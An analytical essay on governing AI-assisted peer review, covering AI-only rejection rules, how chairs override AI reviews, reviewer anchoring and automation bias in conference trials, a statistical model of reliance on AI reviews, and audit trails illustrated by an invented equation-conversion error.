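Boos wants two low scores so that "a single model having an off day" can't sink a paper. This gives limited protection because the paper must pass the test on each of four criteria. Suppose each of the three models wrongly gives a good paper a 3 or lower on any given criterion 10% of the time. If the models err independently, at least two will do so on a given criterion 2.8% of the time, and on at least one of the four criteria about 11% of the time. If all three always make the same mistakes, the second figure rises to 34%. (Both calculations treat the criteria as independent of each other.) Boos concedes that models trained on overlapping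 data may share blind spots, and in the *Nature* study two AI reviewers were far more likely than two humans to make the same point.

The 10% is invented, and a trial might find a lower rate. But the models small enough for a journal to run itself did not do best in the studies of AI reviewing. Boos cites a test by Shen and colleagues in which the best setup of five open models put only 35% of 200 transplantation manuscripts into the right quartile of journal quality. That task differs from scoring a paper against a rubric, but the result gives little reason to let such models reject papers unsupervised.

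Under the default policy, Boos promises that every paper will eventually reach a human unless its author withdraws it, but sets no limit on the number of rounds before that happens. An author who thinks the models are wrong can resubmit the same paper, get similar scores and have it returned again. The routing table also has no row for default-policy papers that average below 3.5 and have two low scores on one criterion, including any paper with straight 3s, though Boos's separate scoring rule returns them to the author. A journal that adopted the design could fix both problems by letting the author demand a human reader after the first return.

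The editor has the power to override but, except in tampering cases, sees the AI scores only at the last stage. Papers that the gate sent back never reach that stage, so the editor can correct a mistaken pass but not a mistaken rejection. The only remedy for the paper with the 4.67 average is for the author to resubmit it under the default policy.

Boos keeps people out of AI-only rejections on the hypothesis, which it proposes to test, that rejection hurts partly because someone witnesses it and that an author may prefer to learn privately that a paper isn't ready. The design keeps a full log of these rejections so that the journal can look for patterns of bias, but no person reviews individual cases. Such an audit might reveal that the models mark down a whole subfield, but it wouldn't rescue a single good paper that received two unlucky scores.

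It is also doubtful whether the opt-in rule fits COPE's advice. Boos says COPE flatly bans using generative AI to write review reports or make publication decisions. One of the two COPE pages cited for this, a 2021 document, contains no such ban, but it does rule out rejection by an AI tool alone. Boos argues that no editorial decision takes place, since the paper never enters the editorial process and the author might as well have decided not to submit. This argument is reasonably convincing for a private check before submission, but less so when someone has submitted a paper to a journal and the journal's own software has returned it under a rule with "rejection" in its name. Boos admits the risk and advises any journal that adopts the rule to state its position publicly.

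### Limiting the power of a single criticism

All these rules treat an AI evaluation as one object, which somebody accepts or discards. Wang and colleagues want venues to control each consequential judgement separately, whether a person or an AI wrote it. They define "evaluative authority" as the capacity of a judgement to shape the final discussion or appear in the reasons for a decision. Under their proposal, a judgement has to earn that authority:

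- Whoever writes a criticism does not also turn it into a score or a recommendation.
- Somebody else checks the criticism before it can count towards the decision.
- People can challenge a judgement at any stage, and the venue can narrow it, downgrade it or remove it from the reasons for the decision.
- If a poorly supported judgement has already influenced a decision, the venue keeps a record of both the judgement and its correction.

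The check covers whether the evidence supports the criticism, whether the critic has understood the paper, and whether the problem is serious enough for the weight it would be given. The evidence does not support the complaint that the air-pollution paper ignored a known bias. A demand to compare a method with one built for a different problem shows that the critic has misunderstood the paper. The complaint about the unpublished details of the CERN analysis is true, but the problem is not serious enough for the weight it would be given.

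If the critic and the checker disagree, the chair compares their arguments on the same three points and looks at the paper if necessary. A judgement still in dispute can stay in the file, but it can't settle the outcome by itself. Handling each judgement separately is more useful than keeping or deleting a whole review, because most bad AI reviews contain some good points.

Wang and colleagues also want criticisms checked before others read them, whereas in ordinary peer review an author's reply or a reviewers' discussion may correct a bad criticism afterward.

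Suppose a paper normally gets four full human reviews and that checking a review takes a quarter as long as writing one. Having a person check every review would raise the human work from four reviews' worth to five. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest a mixed arrangement in which two people write full reviews, which an AI checks, and two others check a single AI critique and then rate the paper themselves. With the same hypothetical ratio, this takes two and a half reviews' worth of human work. All of the saving comes from halving the number of people who write full reviews. A venue that wanted to keep all four full reviews would need extra labour for the checks, and Wang and colleagues suggest that it first check clear accept or reject judgements, claims that would decide the outcome, and points that someone has already challenged.

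They tried the arrangement on one paper, which ICLR had rejected in 2025 after reviewers gave it 3, 6, 6 and 8 out of 10. ChatGPT-5.1 wrote a critique without a score. Four newly recruited researchers assessed that critique and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, where 5 is just below the acceptance threshold and 6 just above it. In the other half of the trial, ChatGPT read the original human reviews with the scores removed and inferred scores of 6, 8, 6 and 8 from the text. An experienced area chair then reviewed all the material and rejected the paper, as ICLR had done.

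One reviewer gave the paper a 3, but ChatGPT judged that the written review supported a 6 and flagged it as superficial, inaccurate and misguided. A chair who sees only the score would not know that the text might not justify it. But ChatGPT flagged all four human reviews for something, and when Wang and colleagues had it check its own critique, it gave the paper an 8 and found no faults, so an AI's approval of its own review should not count as a check.

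All four human checkers found the work easier than ordinary reviewing, and three thought it improved the quality of their output. The fourth thought it reduced quality and worried that the AI critique might be biased. Two of the four never opened the paper, so they could judge whether the critique was coherent but not whether it was true. Part of the time saved may be the time it takes to read a paper.

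A trial with one submission can show that people are able to follow the procedure, but not that it leads to better decisions, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that it does. The trial also left out the authors' reply, which would reveal many factual mistakes.

### What a usable override needs

"Humans make all final decisions" gives a chair responsibility for an AI evaluation but no instructions for setting it aside. To be usable, an override has to be specific. For the review that complained of a missing comparison, the chair who checked the table would sign an override that might read: "Partial override. Weakness 3 is false, because the comparison is in the last row of the results table. Disregard Weakness 3 and the remark in the synopsis that depends on it. The other points stand."

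An override can be full or partial. A full override removes the whole evaluation from the decision, which makes sense if the system garbled the paper or reviewed the wrong version. A partial override removes one claim and everything that depends on it. If chairs can only keep or delete a review, they will tend to keep one with a single serious error, because the rest is useful.

Anyone who overrides an AI evaluation should give a written reason. One or two sentences are enough if they point to a line in the paper or to one of Wang and colleagues' three checks. The same requirement should apply to anyone who confirms an AI rejection, because people in a hurry will agree with the AI if only an override requires an explanation.

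A named person should decide whether to override an AI evaluation. The name can stay hidden from the authors, as reviewers' names usually do, but the chairs need to know it. That person also has to be competent to judge the point at issue, or have the power to pass it to someone who is.

An override works best before anyone else has read the evaluation. If reviewers or chairs have already seen it, they need to know which claim no longer counts, because they may still remember it after it is deleted from the file. If a rejection needs confirmation and no one confirms it by the deadline, the paper should go forward.

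Rerunning the system, as AAAI-26 let its chairs do, is not a substitute for human override. A new run may well fix a badly converted table, but it will probably repeat a mistake about a field's customs.

Editors also need the power to override an AI evaluation that is too favourable, such as when the AI passed a paper with an obvious flaw or praised one written to manipulate it. The venue has to log the original evaluation next to every override, or nobody will be able to tell later whether the human or the AI was right.

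## Whether human judgement stays independent of the AI's

A chair overrides an AI evaluation only if she disagrees with it. If she read the AI review first and based her own view of the paper on it, she may find nothing to disagree with, and then her right to override won't correct the review's errors.

### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. For example, a chair may read in an AI review that a paper lacks a comparison and repeat this in her recommendation without opening the results table. Anchoring is the influence that the first judgement a person sees has on their own. If the AI review calls the paper incremental, a chair may read every page carefully and still think less of it than she would have without the review. Telling her to check more helps against automation bias but does little against anchoring,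 because she has already checked and there is no false fact to find.

Experiments on tasks other than peer review suggest that people defer to algorithms even when they know better. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (Bhargava, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Liel and Zalmanson (2025) in which people often adopted wrong AI recommendations on tasks that they could do perfectly alone. They did so partly because they were uncomfortable contradicting an algorithm that an institution had endorsed, and a conference's official AI review has the same kind of endorsement. However, people conformed less when they thought their decision had serious consequences, and many reviewers presumably think theirs does.

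*What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026), a study of reviewers' experiences at ICLR, says that users may rely too heavily on AI suggestions or reject them even when they are accurate.

### What the conference trials measured

A direct test would give the same papers to comparable reviewers, show an AI review to a random half of the reviewers, and put some false claims into the AI reviews. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) explains that, in any profession, if chance decides which cases come with an AI recommendation and the AI can affect the outcome only through the human, the difference between the two groups of cases is the AI's influence. The large conference trials of 2025 and 2026 each tested something a little different.

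AAAI-26 gave an AI review to every paper in full review, so it had no comparison group. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that more than half of the committee members and chairs who answered the organisers' survey said the AI review had not changed their evaluation. These answers are weak evidence of independent judgement, because people usually don't know when they have been anchored.

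*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at ICLR 2025. The LLM system used in the trial commented on the reviews and gave no opinion of the papers. It asked reviewers to make vague criticisms specific, pointed to passages that might already answer their questions, and objected to unprofessional remarks. The comments appeared about an hour after a reviewer submitted their review, and only that reviewer and the program chairs could see them.

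Thakkar and colleagues randomly selected 22,467 of 44,831 reviews for feedback, and 18,946 received it. Reviewers updated 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback and 9.4% of the control reviews. The first figure excludes selected reviews that got no feedback, most of them because they were already well written, so the comparison slightly overstates the feedback's effect. But even if reviewers had updated none of those, the rate among all selected reviews would be 22.4%, so the feedback clearly changed what reviewers wrote.

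The AI's suggestions hardly changed reviewers' verdicts. Average changes in score did not differ significantly between reviews selected to receive suggestions and those that were not. ICLR accepted 32.3% of the papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could also be due to chance. This is mildly reassuring, but the reviewers had already committed to a score, and the AI did not recommend one. Thakkar and colleagues counted how many suggestions reviewers adopted, which doesn't show how often they adopted a wrong one.

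Two of the published examples are more informative than the averages. One reviewer complained that a paper dealt only with image classification. The AI suggested two questions about extending the method to other visual tasks, and the reviewer pasted both into the review word for word. The authors and the area chair would have assumed the reviewer had written them. Another reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The AI pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead. The AI was right and the reviewer accepted the correction, but still demanded more experiments.

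At ICML 2026, Kim and colleagues randomised the rules on LLM use. Among papers whose authors accepted either rule, they moved 1,686 to a ban on LLMs and left 15,191 under a looser rule that allowed limited help. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers moved to the ban and 26.5% of those left under the looser rule. They also compared reviewers randomly assigned to one rule or the other, on 940 papers that had reviews from both groups. The two groups' average scores differed by 0.002 points on a six-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.067 to 0.071.

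This result is weaker evidence than it looks that LLMs don't affect reviewers' judgement, because neither rule put an AI verdict in front of reviewers and many people broke the rules. Pangram, a program that classifies text as human- or AI-written, labelled 48.2% of a sample of reviews under the ban as human-written, and 35.4% under the looser rule. If the rule affected scores only through that 13-point gap in LLM use, the confidence interval would still allow a shift of more than half a point in the affected reviews. If the gap was 69 points, as the survey after the conference suggests, the trial would rule out a shift of more than about a tenth of a point.

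Average scores are also a poor test for anchoring. If LLMs raised the scores of some papers and lowered those of others, the average could stay the same while reviewers' scores for each paper moved closer together.

Chairs may be easier to sway than reviewers. Kim and colleagues found that each additional 1,000 characters in the average length of a paper's reviews was associated with area chairs rating the reviews' quality 0.20 points higher, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Longer reviews may be better, but Kim and colleagues also cite a NeurIPS 2022 experiment in which people gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had padded without adding useful information. An AI system can write a long, fluent review of any paper, so a chair may well give that review more credit than its content deserves.

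The NeurIPS 2026 experiment comes closer to testing this directly. NeurIPS randomly assigns each participating reviewer's papers to one of three conditions: no help, open-ended LLM use, or LLM use with more structured guidance. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing the condition. The organisers log all exchanges between reviewers and the LLM, so they should be able to trace a claim in a review back to the model. But reviewers decide what to ask the LLM rather than receiving a finished AI review. No results seem to be public yet.

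EMNLP 2026 won't show whether human judgement stays independent of AI reviews, because only authors see them. The University of Texas at Austin's *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026* (2026) describes a comparison of how useful and accurate the reviews are, but no results are public so far.

### How much weight is too much

Bhargava and colleagues use a mathematical model to ask what happens when several reviewers see the same AI review. They propose that a journal run its own AI system on every submission and give reviewers the AI review together with the author's response to it. In the model, a paper's quality is a single number, and each reviewer and the AI estimate it with some error. A reviewer's report mixes the two estimates:

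report = (1 − w) × the reviewer's own estimate + w × the AI's estimate

Here w is the weight the reviewer gives to the AI, from 0 (ignoring it) to almost 1 (copying it). The editor averages the reports. The measure of failure is the error variance, the average squared distance between an estimate and the paper's true quality.

Take three reviewers, let each of them and the AI have an error variance of 1 when working alone, and let all the errors be independent. Averaging shrinks the reviewers' own errors because they partly cancel out. The AI's error is the same in all three reports, so it does not cancel:

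panel's error variance = w² + (1 − w)² / 3

In the general version, the AI's own error variance multiplies w², and the second term shrinks as reviewers become more skilled, more numerous or less rushed. The equations follow correctly from the assumptions, and they give these values for the simple case:

| Weight on the AI (w) | Error variance of one report | Error variance of the panel | Correlation between two reviewers' errors | Error variance of the panel if one reviewer never sees the AI review |
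|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.9 | 0.38 |

The best weight for the AI is 0.25, because it then counts as a fourth, equal reviewer, and four independent reviewers have an error variance of 0.25. At 0.5, adding the AI no longer improves accuracy. At 0.75, the panel is less accurate than two people working without AI, whose error variance would be 0.5. Recruiting more reviewers then barely helps, because the AI alone contributes 0.56 to the error variance, however many people are on the panel.

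The second column shows that a single reviewer who is exactly as reliable as the AI does best by giving it half the weight, which halves the error variance of that report. If all three reviewers do this, the panel is no more accurate than it would be without AI. At a weight of 0.75, each report is still more accurate than one written without AI, but the panel is much less accurate. An experiment that scores reviewers one at a time could therefore find that AI helps them even when it makes the panel's decisions worse.

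Nobody knows what w is in real peer review, but it can determine whether adding an AI review reduces error. In one numerical example, Bhargava and colleagues replace three reviewers with two, give each 50% more time, and add an AI review that is noisier than a human one. With w at 0.2, the error variance falls from 0.476 to 0.463. Putting other weights into their formula shows that this arrangement has a lower error variance than the three humans only if w is between about 0.15 and 0.31. At 0.5, the error variance is 0.65. A journal that hasn't measured w therefore can't tell from this example whether cutting a reviewer would make its evaluations more accurate.

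The model also assumes that the AI is as likely to overrate a paper as to underrate it, which is doubtful. In tests by Baumann and colleagues, GPT gave ICLR papers an average score of 7.3 and Claude gave 6.1, while human reviewers gave 4.3. Verma and his co-authors had six OpenAI models review 137 manuscripts from a 2017 language-processing conference. The conference accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions, but four of the models accepted nearly all the manuscripts. If the AI scores papers three points too high and w is 0.25, every report rises by 0.75 points, and averaging the reports doesn't remove any of it. A uniform rise would leave the ranking of papers intact, but an AI that overrates some kinds of paper more than others would change which ones are accepted.

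A simple precaution is to withhold the AI review from one of the three reviewers, a variant that Bhargava and colleagues mention in a note as worth studying. The last column of the table shows the error variance their formula gives for this variant. If the other two reviewers rely on the AI at the ideal rate, withholding the review raises the error variance only from 0.25 to 0.26. If they rely on it heavily, the error variance falls from 0.58 to 0.38. However, the third reviewer gets no help from the AI and may take longer.

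### What agreement among reviewers proves

When three reviewers make the same criticism, an editor naturally takes it as confirmed, which is reasonable if they worked separately. As an invented example, suppose a reviewer working alone would fault a broken proof 60% of the time and a sound one 10% of the time. All three would then fault a broken proof in about 22% of cases and a sound one in 0.1%, so their agreement is 216 times as likely if the proof is broken as if it is sound.

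If all three first read an AI review that calls the proof wrong, and each accepts the claim unchecked half the time, they will all fault a broken proof in 51% of cases and a sound one in 17%. Their agreement is now only about three times as likely when the proof is broken as when it is sound. The editor sees the same three reports whether or not the reviewers read the AI review first.

She can recover some of the lost information by reading the reports alongside the AI review. A reviewer who gives a counterexample or names the line where the proof fails, when the AI did neither, has probably worked through the argument. If three reports repeat the AI's claim and add nothing to it, she should count the claim once.

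Removing the official AI review would not guarantee independence either, since reviewers can consult chatbots in private. Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between the scores of AI reviewers, but only 0.15 between AI and human scores, so two reviewers who each consult a chatbot may agree mainly because the chatbots do. Bhargava and colleagues see this as a reason to have an official AI review, because the journal at least knows its contents and can compare the reports with it. Their argument is fair if the official review replaces the private ones. They expect it to reduce the incentive to consult a chatbot, but concede that some reviewers will still do so.

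### Remedies and their costs

The most promising remedy is to have people judge before they see the AI's output, as AAAI and AISTATS require of reviewers. This also helps show whether the AI changed their judgement. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), an experiment with online workers, recorded each worker's first choice before showing the AI's recommendation, because otherwise workers who followed the AI would look the same as workers who already agreed with it. A venue can get the same information by keeping the versions of a review written before and after the reviewer sees the AI's output.

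The drawback is that the reviewer must first do the whole job without the AI, so the AI saves no reading time. The reviewer can also hold too closely to their first opinion. The workers in that experiment could tell that someone was tracking how often they took the AI's advice. Reviewers in the same position may defend a mistake rather than be seen following the AI.

The rule should also cover chairs. At AAAI-26, chairs had access to the AI reviews early enough that some could have read one before any human review arrived.

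Hiding the AI's scores removes the part that is easiest to copy. A reviewer can adopt a "3 out of 10" without thinking, whereas a written criticism at least refers to something in the paper. Bhargava and colleagues would forbid the AI to recommend acceptance or rejection and would show reviewers a list of flags that they can expand to see the evidence. Boos would hide the scores from human reviewers altogether. But hiding a score also keeps it from reviewers who would have used it well, and harsh wording can anchor a reader too. A conference could test which part anchors reviewers by borrowing the design of *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), which is not about peer review. Some participants saw only the AI's recommendation, some saw only the evidence for and against, and some saw both. Another group had to click a button to see the evidence for either side.

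Requiring reasons works only if reviewers must say what they checked, because a chatbot can write an impressive version of "I agree with the AI review" in seconds. Writing a five-minute note on each of the 22,977 AI reviews at AAAI-26 would have taken about 1,900 hours, so a large venue might ask for one only where an AI claim would decide the outcome.

A venue can also assign someone to argue against the AI review, which gives the chair a reason to open the paper even when everyone else agrees. This remedy takes the most labour, because every paper needs another person, and a critic assigned to object may talk the chair out of a correct finding. It would be better to ask this person to check the AI's most damaging claim and report whether it holds up. A second AI model could act as the critic for very little money, but it may well miss the same things as the first.

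The evidence for all four is limited. In the ICLR trial, every reviewer judged the paper before seeing the AI's output, so the trial can't show what would have happened if the AI's output had come first. NeurIPS may provide the first useful comparison, between guided and open-ended use of an LLM.

### When people reject correct findings

All these remedies reduce the weight people give to the AI, which is harmful if they already give it too little. In the worked case, a panel that ignores the AI review has the same error variance as one that gives it half the weight.

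The loss from ignoring AI reviews could be large, because human reviewers miss a great deal. Kim and colleagues mention an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted, while GPT-4, now an old model, could find certain flaws. If King and Worthington are right that AI reviews now beat those of well-paid experts, a reviewer who dismisses them on principle discards some of the best criticism available, which hurts readers of the published paper even if its author is pleased.

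AI reviews can also shift people's standards without anyone accepting or rejecting a particular claim. Bhargava and colleagues give the example of a system that keeps flagging missing robustness checks, which are extra analyses that test whether a result holds under different assumptions. Reviewers may start to expect these checks everywhere and reject papers they would once have passed. This change could also mean that the system has taught them to notice a real weakness. Bhargava and colleagues suggest withholding the AI review from a random group of reviewers and comparing acceptance rates and reasons for rejection. The same comparison would show how much reviewers rely on the AI, which a count of overrides alone cannot show.

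Until a venue has such figures, its chair should check the AI's factual claims against the paper, whatever she thinks of AI. On novelty and importance, she and the reviewers should write down their own views before they read the AI's.

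## What the record of an AI evaluation should contain

A chair who doubts a claim in an AI review can usually check it against the paper. If the claim is false, though, she cannot learn from the review and the paper where the error arose, whether it affected other papers, or who relied on it. To answer these questions, the venue needs an audit trail, a time-ordered record of the inputs, steps, outputs and human actions behind the evaluation. The venue has to save most of this record while the evaluation runs, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it later.

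### What each step should leave behind

| Step | What to keep | Question it answers later |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | The exact file, its version and time of receipt | Did the system evaluate the right version? |
| Conversion | The text that the model received, the converter's version, any manual repair | Did the model receive what the author wrote? |
| Instructions | The exact prompts and the version of the rubric | Did every paper face the same criteria? |
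| Model run | Model name and dated version, settings, time, failed calls and retries | Did every paper get the same system? |
| Searches and tools | Queries and where they went, sources retrieved, code and its results | Does a source or calculation support the claim? |
| Intermediate findings | Each draft finding, its place in the paper, every later change | Did the system miss a point, or find it and drop it? |
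| Output | Every version of the review, with any score or flag | What exactly did people receive? |
| Human reading | Who opened which version, and when | Had a reviewer already formed a view? |
| Override | The claim set aside, the person, the reason, the time | Who corrected what, and were they right? |
| Reply, appeal and outcome | The author's text, who considered it, the decision and its reasons | Did anyone answer the objection? |

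The conversion row is the easiest to neglect, since a venue that has the PDF may assume it can repeat the conversion. But a second conversion may produce different text, because olmOCR, the converter used at AAAI-26, is built on a vision-language model. Biswas and colleagues also manually converted a few AAAI-26 papers with unusual graphics formats and ran them again, so a general statement that the conference used olmOCR would be misleading for those papers.

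Some venues may also change the text on purpose. In Boos's proposed workflow, software replaces authors' citations of their own work with a marker such as "[AUTHOR, year]" before the models read the paper. The same models then score citation integrity, and unverifiable citations earn the lowest mark. An author who often cites their own work could lose points because of these replacements, and only a record of them would reveal the cause.

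The record should include the system's settings, since they can affect the review. For example, AAAI-26 set its search tool's location to the United States, which can affect what related work the model finds. The software also retried failed calls up to five times. A venue should log each attempt and mark the one it used. It should also keep every version when a chair regenerates a review. If the new version overwrites the old one, nobody can tell whether the chair fixed a garbled table or reran the system until she got the review she wanted.

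Intermediate findings are worth keeping because some never reach the final review. Biswas and colleagues tested the AAAI-26 system on 154 papers, each with a planted error in how it presented its significance. The stage that checked for such errors detected 82, but the final reviews mentioned only 69, so at least 13 detected errors were left out. An editor with only the final reviews would not know that the system had detected them.

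The reading log shows the order in which people opened the reviews, but opening a review doesn't prove that someone read it. If a chair opened the AI review three days before any human review, anchoring is at least possible.

### An equation lost in conversion

Suppose an invented paper, submission 4127, describes a training method that takes steps of size 1/√(t + 1), where t counts the steps. Theorem 2 states that the method converges, and its proof needs the step size to shrink towards zero. The converter ends the root sign too early and writes 1/√t + 1, which shrinks towards 1 instead. The record might look like this:

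| Step | Entry for submission 4127 |
|---|---|
| Submission | PDF version 2, received 3 August 2026, 14:02. Fingerprint 9f3a… |
| Conversion | Converter 1.8, 4 August, no manual repair. Fingerprint c41e… Equation 7 reads "1/√t + 1" |
| Instructions | Correctness prompt 3.2, rubric 1.4. The prompt tells the model to take equations from the converted text |
| Model run | Model M, version of 1 July 2026, high reasoning effort, 4 August. First call timed out, second call used |
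| Searches and tools | No search. Python result: step size at t = 9,999 is 1.01 |
| Intermediate findings | Finding 12: "The step size tends to 1, so the proof of Theorem 2 fails." Source: equation 7. Self-check against the converted text: keep |
| Output | Review version 1, no score. Weakness 1: "The convergence proof is invalid" (finding 12) |
| Human reading | Chair C opened the AI review on 2 September and the human reviews on 5 September |
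| Override | None |
| Reply | None. The venue allowed no reply before this decision |
| Decision | Chair C rejected the paper on 10 September, citing Weakness 1 |
| Appeal | 14 September: "The root in equation 7 covers t + 1. See page 5 of the PDF" |
| Outcome | 21 September: Officer D found a conversion error, struck out Weakness 1 and reopened the decision |

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the code, so Officer D can confirm that she has the same PDF and converted text that the software used.

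She works backwards from Weakness 1. It matches finding 12, so the model did not introduce the error when it wrote up the review. The Python result is right for the formula it used, because 1/√9,999 + 1 is about 1.01. That formula matches the converted text, so the model copied it correctly. But the converted text does not match page 5 of the PDF, where the step size at t = 9,999 is exactly 0.01. The converter therefore introduced the error.

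Both of the system's checks made things worse here. The calculation made a false claim look verified, and the self-check compared the claim with the same corrupted text.

Officer D could have reversed the decision with just the PDF and the review, but she would probably have blamed the model's mathematics and left the converter in use. With the record, she can look for the same damage in every other paper that went through converter 1.8, including those whose authors never appealed.

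A venue can record much of this using PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013. PROV describes how a digital object was produced in terms of entities, activities and agents. In the example, the PDF, the converted text and the review are entities, the conversion and the model run are activities, and Chair C, Officer D and the software are agents. PROV also defines standard relations between these, so a program can record that finding 12 derives from the converted text, which derives from the PDF, and can then list everything else that derives from the faulty converter's output. PROV has no specific terms for an override, the reason for one, or who may read an entry, so venues would have to agree on those themselves.

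### Systems that keep inspectable steps

Several research systems already save much of the information listed in the intermediate-findings row. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) describes a small model that reads a paper section by section and logs the paper's claims, questions about them, and notes. Each entry has an identifier, the section it came from, the step at which the model wrote it, and a history of changes. A claim starts out as "to be verified" and can become supported, weak or invalid. For example, if an introduction claims robustness across domains but the experiments cover only one, the model can record the gap next to the claim. The software rejects any strength or weakness in the final review that doesn't cite a log entry.

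Two experts audited 120 of these strengths and weaknesses, taken from reviews of 30 papers. The cited log entries supported 98.3% of them, but only 87.2% of the entries were faithful to the paper. Overall, 84.2% of the points passed both tests and 19 points did not. In 17 of those 19, the review matched the log but the log was wrong about the paper, so a checker who compared the review with the log without opening the paper would have caught only the other 2. The typical faults were numbers read from the wrong row or column of a table and explanations of results that the paper never gives.

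For disputes about earlier work, *EGTR-Review* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes the more useful record. Its software splits a paper into passages, notes the position of each, searches for related publications and keeps up to three per passage. It then labels the evidence as strong support for the passage, strong evidence against it, weak evidence (only weakly relevant titles, abstracts or metadata) or no evidence found. A fifth label marks passages that no publication could confirm, such as matters of style. If a review claims that an earlier paper already proved the main theorem, but the stored label is "weak evidence", the author can point out that the system had little more than an abstract to go on.

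Researchers checked reviews of 50 papers by hand. They could link 90.4% of the full system's comments to a passage, an experimental setting or a retrieved source, compared with 81.2% of the comments from a cheaper version. The paper or the retrieved sources supported 82.3% of the full system's factual claims and 74.6% of the cheaper version's. About a quarter of the cheaper version's factual claims were therefore unsupported, even though most of its comments could be linked to a passage, setting or source.

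Disputes also change a review over time, and neither of these two designs has an obvious place for the author's reply. EquiReview-R, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) present in *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review*, comes closer. It separates the criticisms that readers see from a history that nobody may overwrite. Each criticism comes with the evidence for and against it and a condition that would settle it. If the system refutes a criticism, narrows it or merges it with another, the visible review changes and the history keeps the old version. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an author's reply could enter as new evidence in the same way. The settling condition would particularly help authors, because they would know what they need to show.

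Across 271 papers, 8.1% of EquiReview-R's reviews kept a major criticism that should have been dropped or narrowed, compared with 15.5% for the system it started from. But models from a single family made all those judgements, with no human experts, and their agreement on whether a criticism was major was only 0.52. EquiReview-R also marked the reviews of 142 papers as finished, and for the other 129 it listed the open questions and the evidence needed to answer them. A chair could use those lists to decide what to read first.

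None of these three papers reports that an editor or chair used the record to correct a decision. The nearest real case is AAAI-26, where the organisers inspected outputs and reprocessed the few papers that needed manual conversion. They corrected evaluations before any decision was made, and they had built the system themselves. Nobody has tested whether an appeals officer who has never seen the software could follow a log of forty entries. The three designs also mainly record what the AI did, so a venue that adopted one would still have to record who read the review, who overrode it and why.

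The records would need little storage. EGTR-Review's full version processes about 309,000 tokens (word fragments) per paper. At roughly four characters per token, saving that much text for each of the 22,977 papers at AAAI-26 would take about 28 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

### Reruns and stated reasons

Even a complete record may not make the evaluation reproducible. A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same model with the same settings can produce a different review. AAAI ran its system several times on the same inputs to check for consistency, but Biswas and colleagues give no figure for how much the reviews varied.

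The published literature also changes between a review and its appeal. A preprint that AAAI-26's model had to disregard in September may have appeared in a journal by January, so rerunning the model for an appeal could produce an objection that was not in the original review.

Companies also update and retire the models they host. AAAI promised not to change its review algorithm mid-cycle, but a venue that rents a model can make that promise only for its own part of the system. Boos wants journals to log the model's build and the time of each run, partly to guard against unannounced updates. Logging the version doesn't make a retired model available again, but a journal that runs an open model on its own computers, as Boos proposes, can archive the model itself.

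When a rerun is possible, it is most informative if it changes only one thing. Officer D could correct equation 7 and run the system ten times with each version of the text. If the criticism appears in nine of the ten runs with the corrupted equation and in none with the corrected one, the conversion error almost certainly caused it. She would learn very little from rerunning the corrupted version alone, because the same false claim would probably recur most of the time.

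A model's own explanation is no substitute for such tests, because it can be convincing and still have had little to do with the verdict. The way Fang and colleagues trained ProReviewer shows how this could happen. They gave a much larger model finished human reviews and had it write out an investigation that would lead to each one. They then used about 31,000 of these reconstructed steps to train ProReviewer to keep its log, so its training examples were written to fit conclusions that human reviewers had already reached.

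However, there is good evidence that the model relies on the log. At each step, the model's only input is the paper's title and table of contents, the latest passage it fetched, and the log, so anything else it found earlier has to come through the log. When Fang and colleagues replaced the log with free-form reasoning and retrained the system, its average quality score fell from 0.57 to 0.35.

That argument works better for the criticisms than for the overall score. A weakness has to cite log entries, but the score doesn't, and training rewarded the model for coming close to the average human score. A 4 out of 10 could therefore reflect anything that helps predict human reviewers' scores, such as the topic or the polish of the writing. If a venue used such a score for triage, it would be rejecting papers based on the least documented part of the review. One entry in the audit even had a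 status that contradicted the reasoning written next to it.

Boos would have each model justify its assessment on every criterion before giving a score. A checker can then verify the justification, but the score may not follow from it. In an appeal, it is safer to use a stated reason to find the relevant page and then check whether the claim is true. Officer D, for example, could see that equation 7 was wrong without knowing what went on inside the model.

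### Confidentiality

Authors submit unpublished work in confidence, and a full audit trail contains all of it. AAAI-26 protected them with a contract under which OpenAI kept no log of its models' inputs or outputs and held the data only in temporary server memory. OpenAI therefore cannot supply a missing record when somebody questions a decision months later, so a venue with such a contract has to save every output as soon as it arrives.

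AAAI-26 saved logs and reports from all stages for later audits, though Biswas and colleagues don't state who may read them or for how long. AAAI's guide calls the copy of each manuscript used for the AI review "ephemeral". If the converted text disappeared along with that copy, nobody could now trace an error like the one in equation 7.

A no-storage contract may also protect less than it appears to. Boos points out that Anthropic, another model provider, can keep material for up to two years under such an agreement if its systems flag a violation of its usage policy. Literature searches could also leak details of a paper. EGTR-Review sends queries to three outside services, and when a search fails it adds method names, datasets and key terms from the paper. A contract with the model's provider doesn't necessarily bind a search company. The record should therefore include each query and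 its destination, so that an author can find out who else received details of their idea.

### Who may see what

Most people involved in a decision need only part of the record. A reasonable division would be:

| Part of the record | Author | People deciding on the paper | Person handling an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted file and converted text | Yes, from the start | Yes | Yes |
| AI review, with the sources and calculations behind each claim | Yes, when the venue releases reviews | Yes, after writing down their own view | Yes |
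| Findings that the system dropped or refuted | Only if they bear on the appeal | No | Yes |
| Rubric | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exact prompts | Version number only | Version number only | Yes |
| Who opened what, and when | Roles and times, without names | No | Yes |
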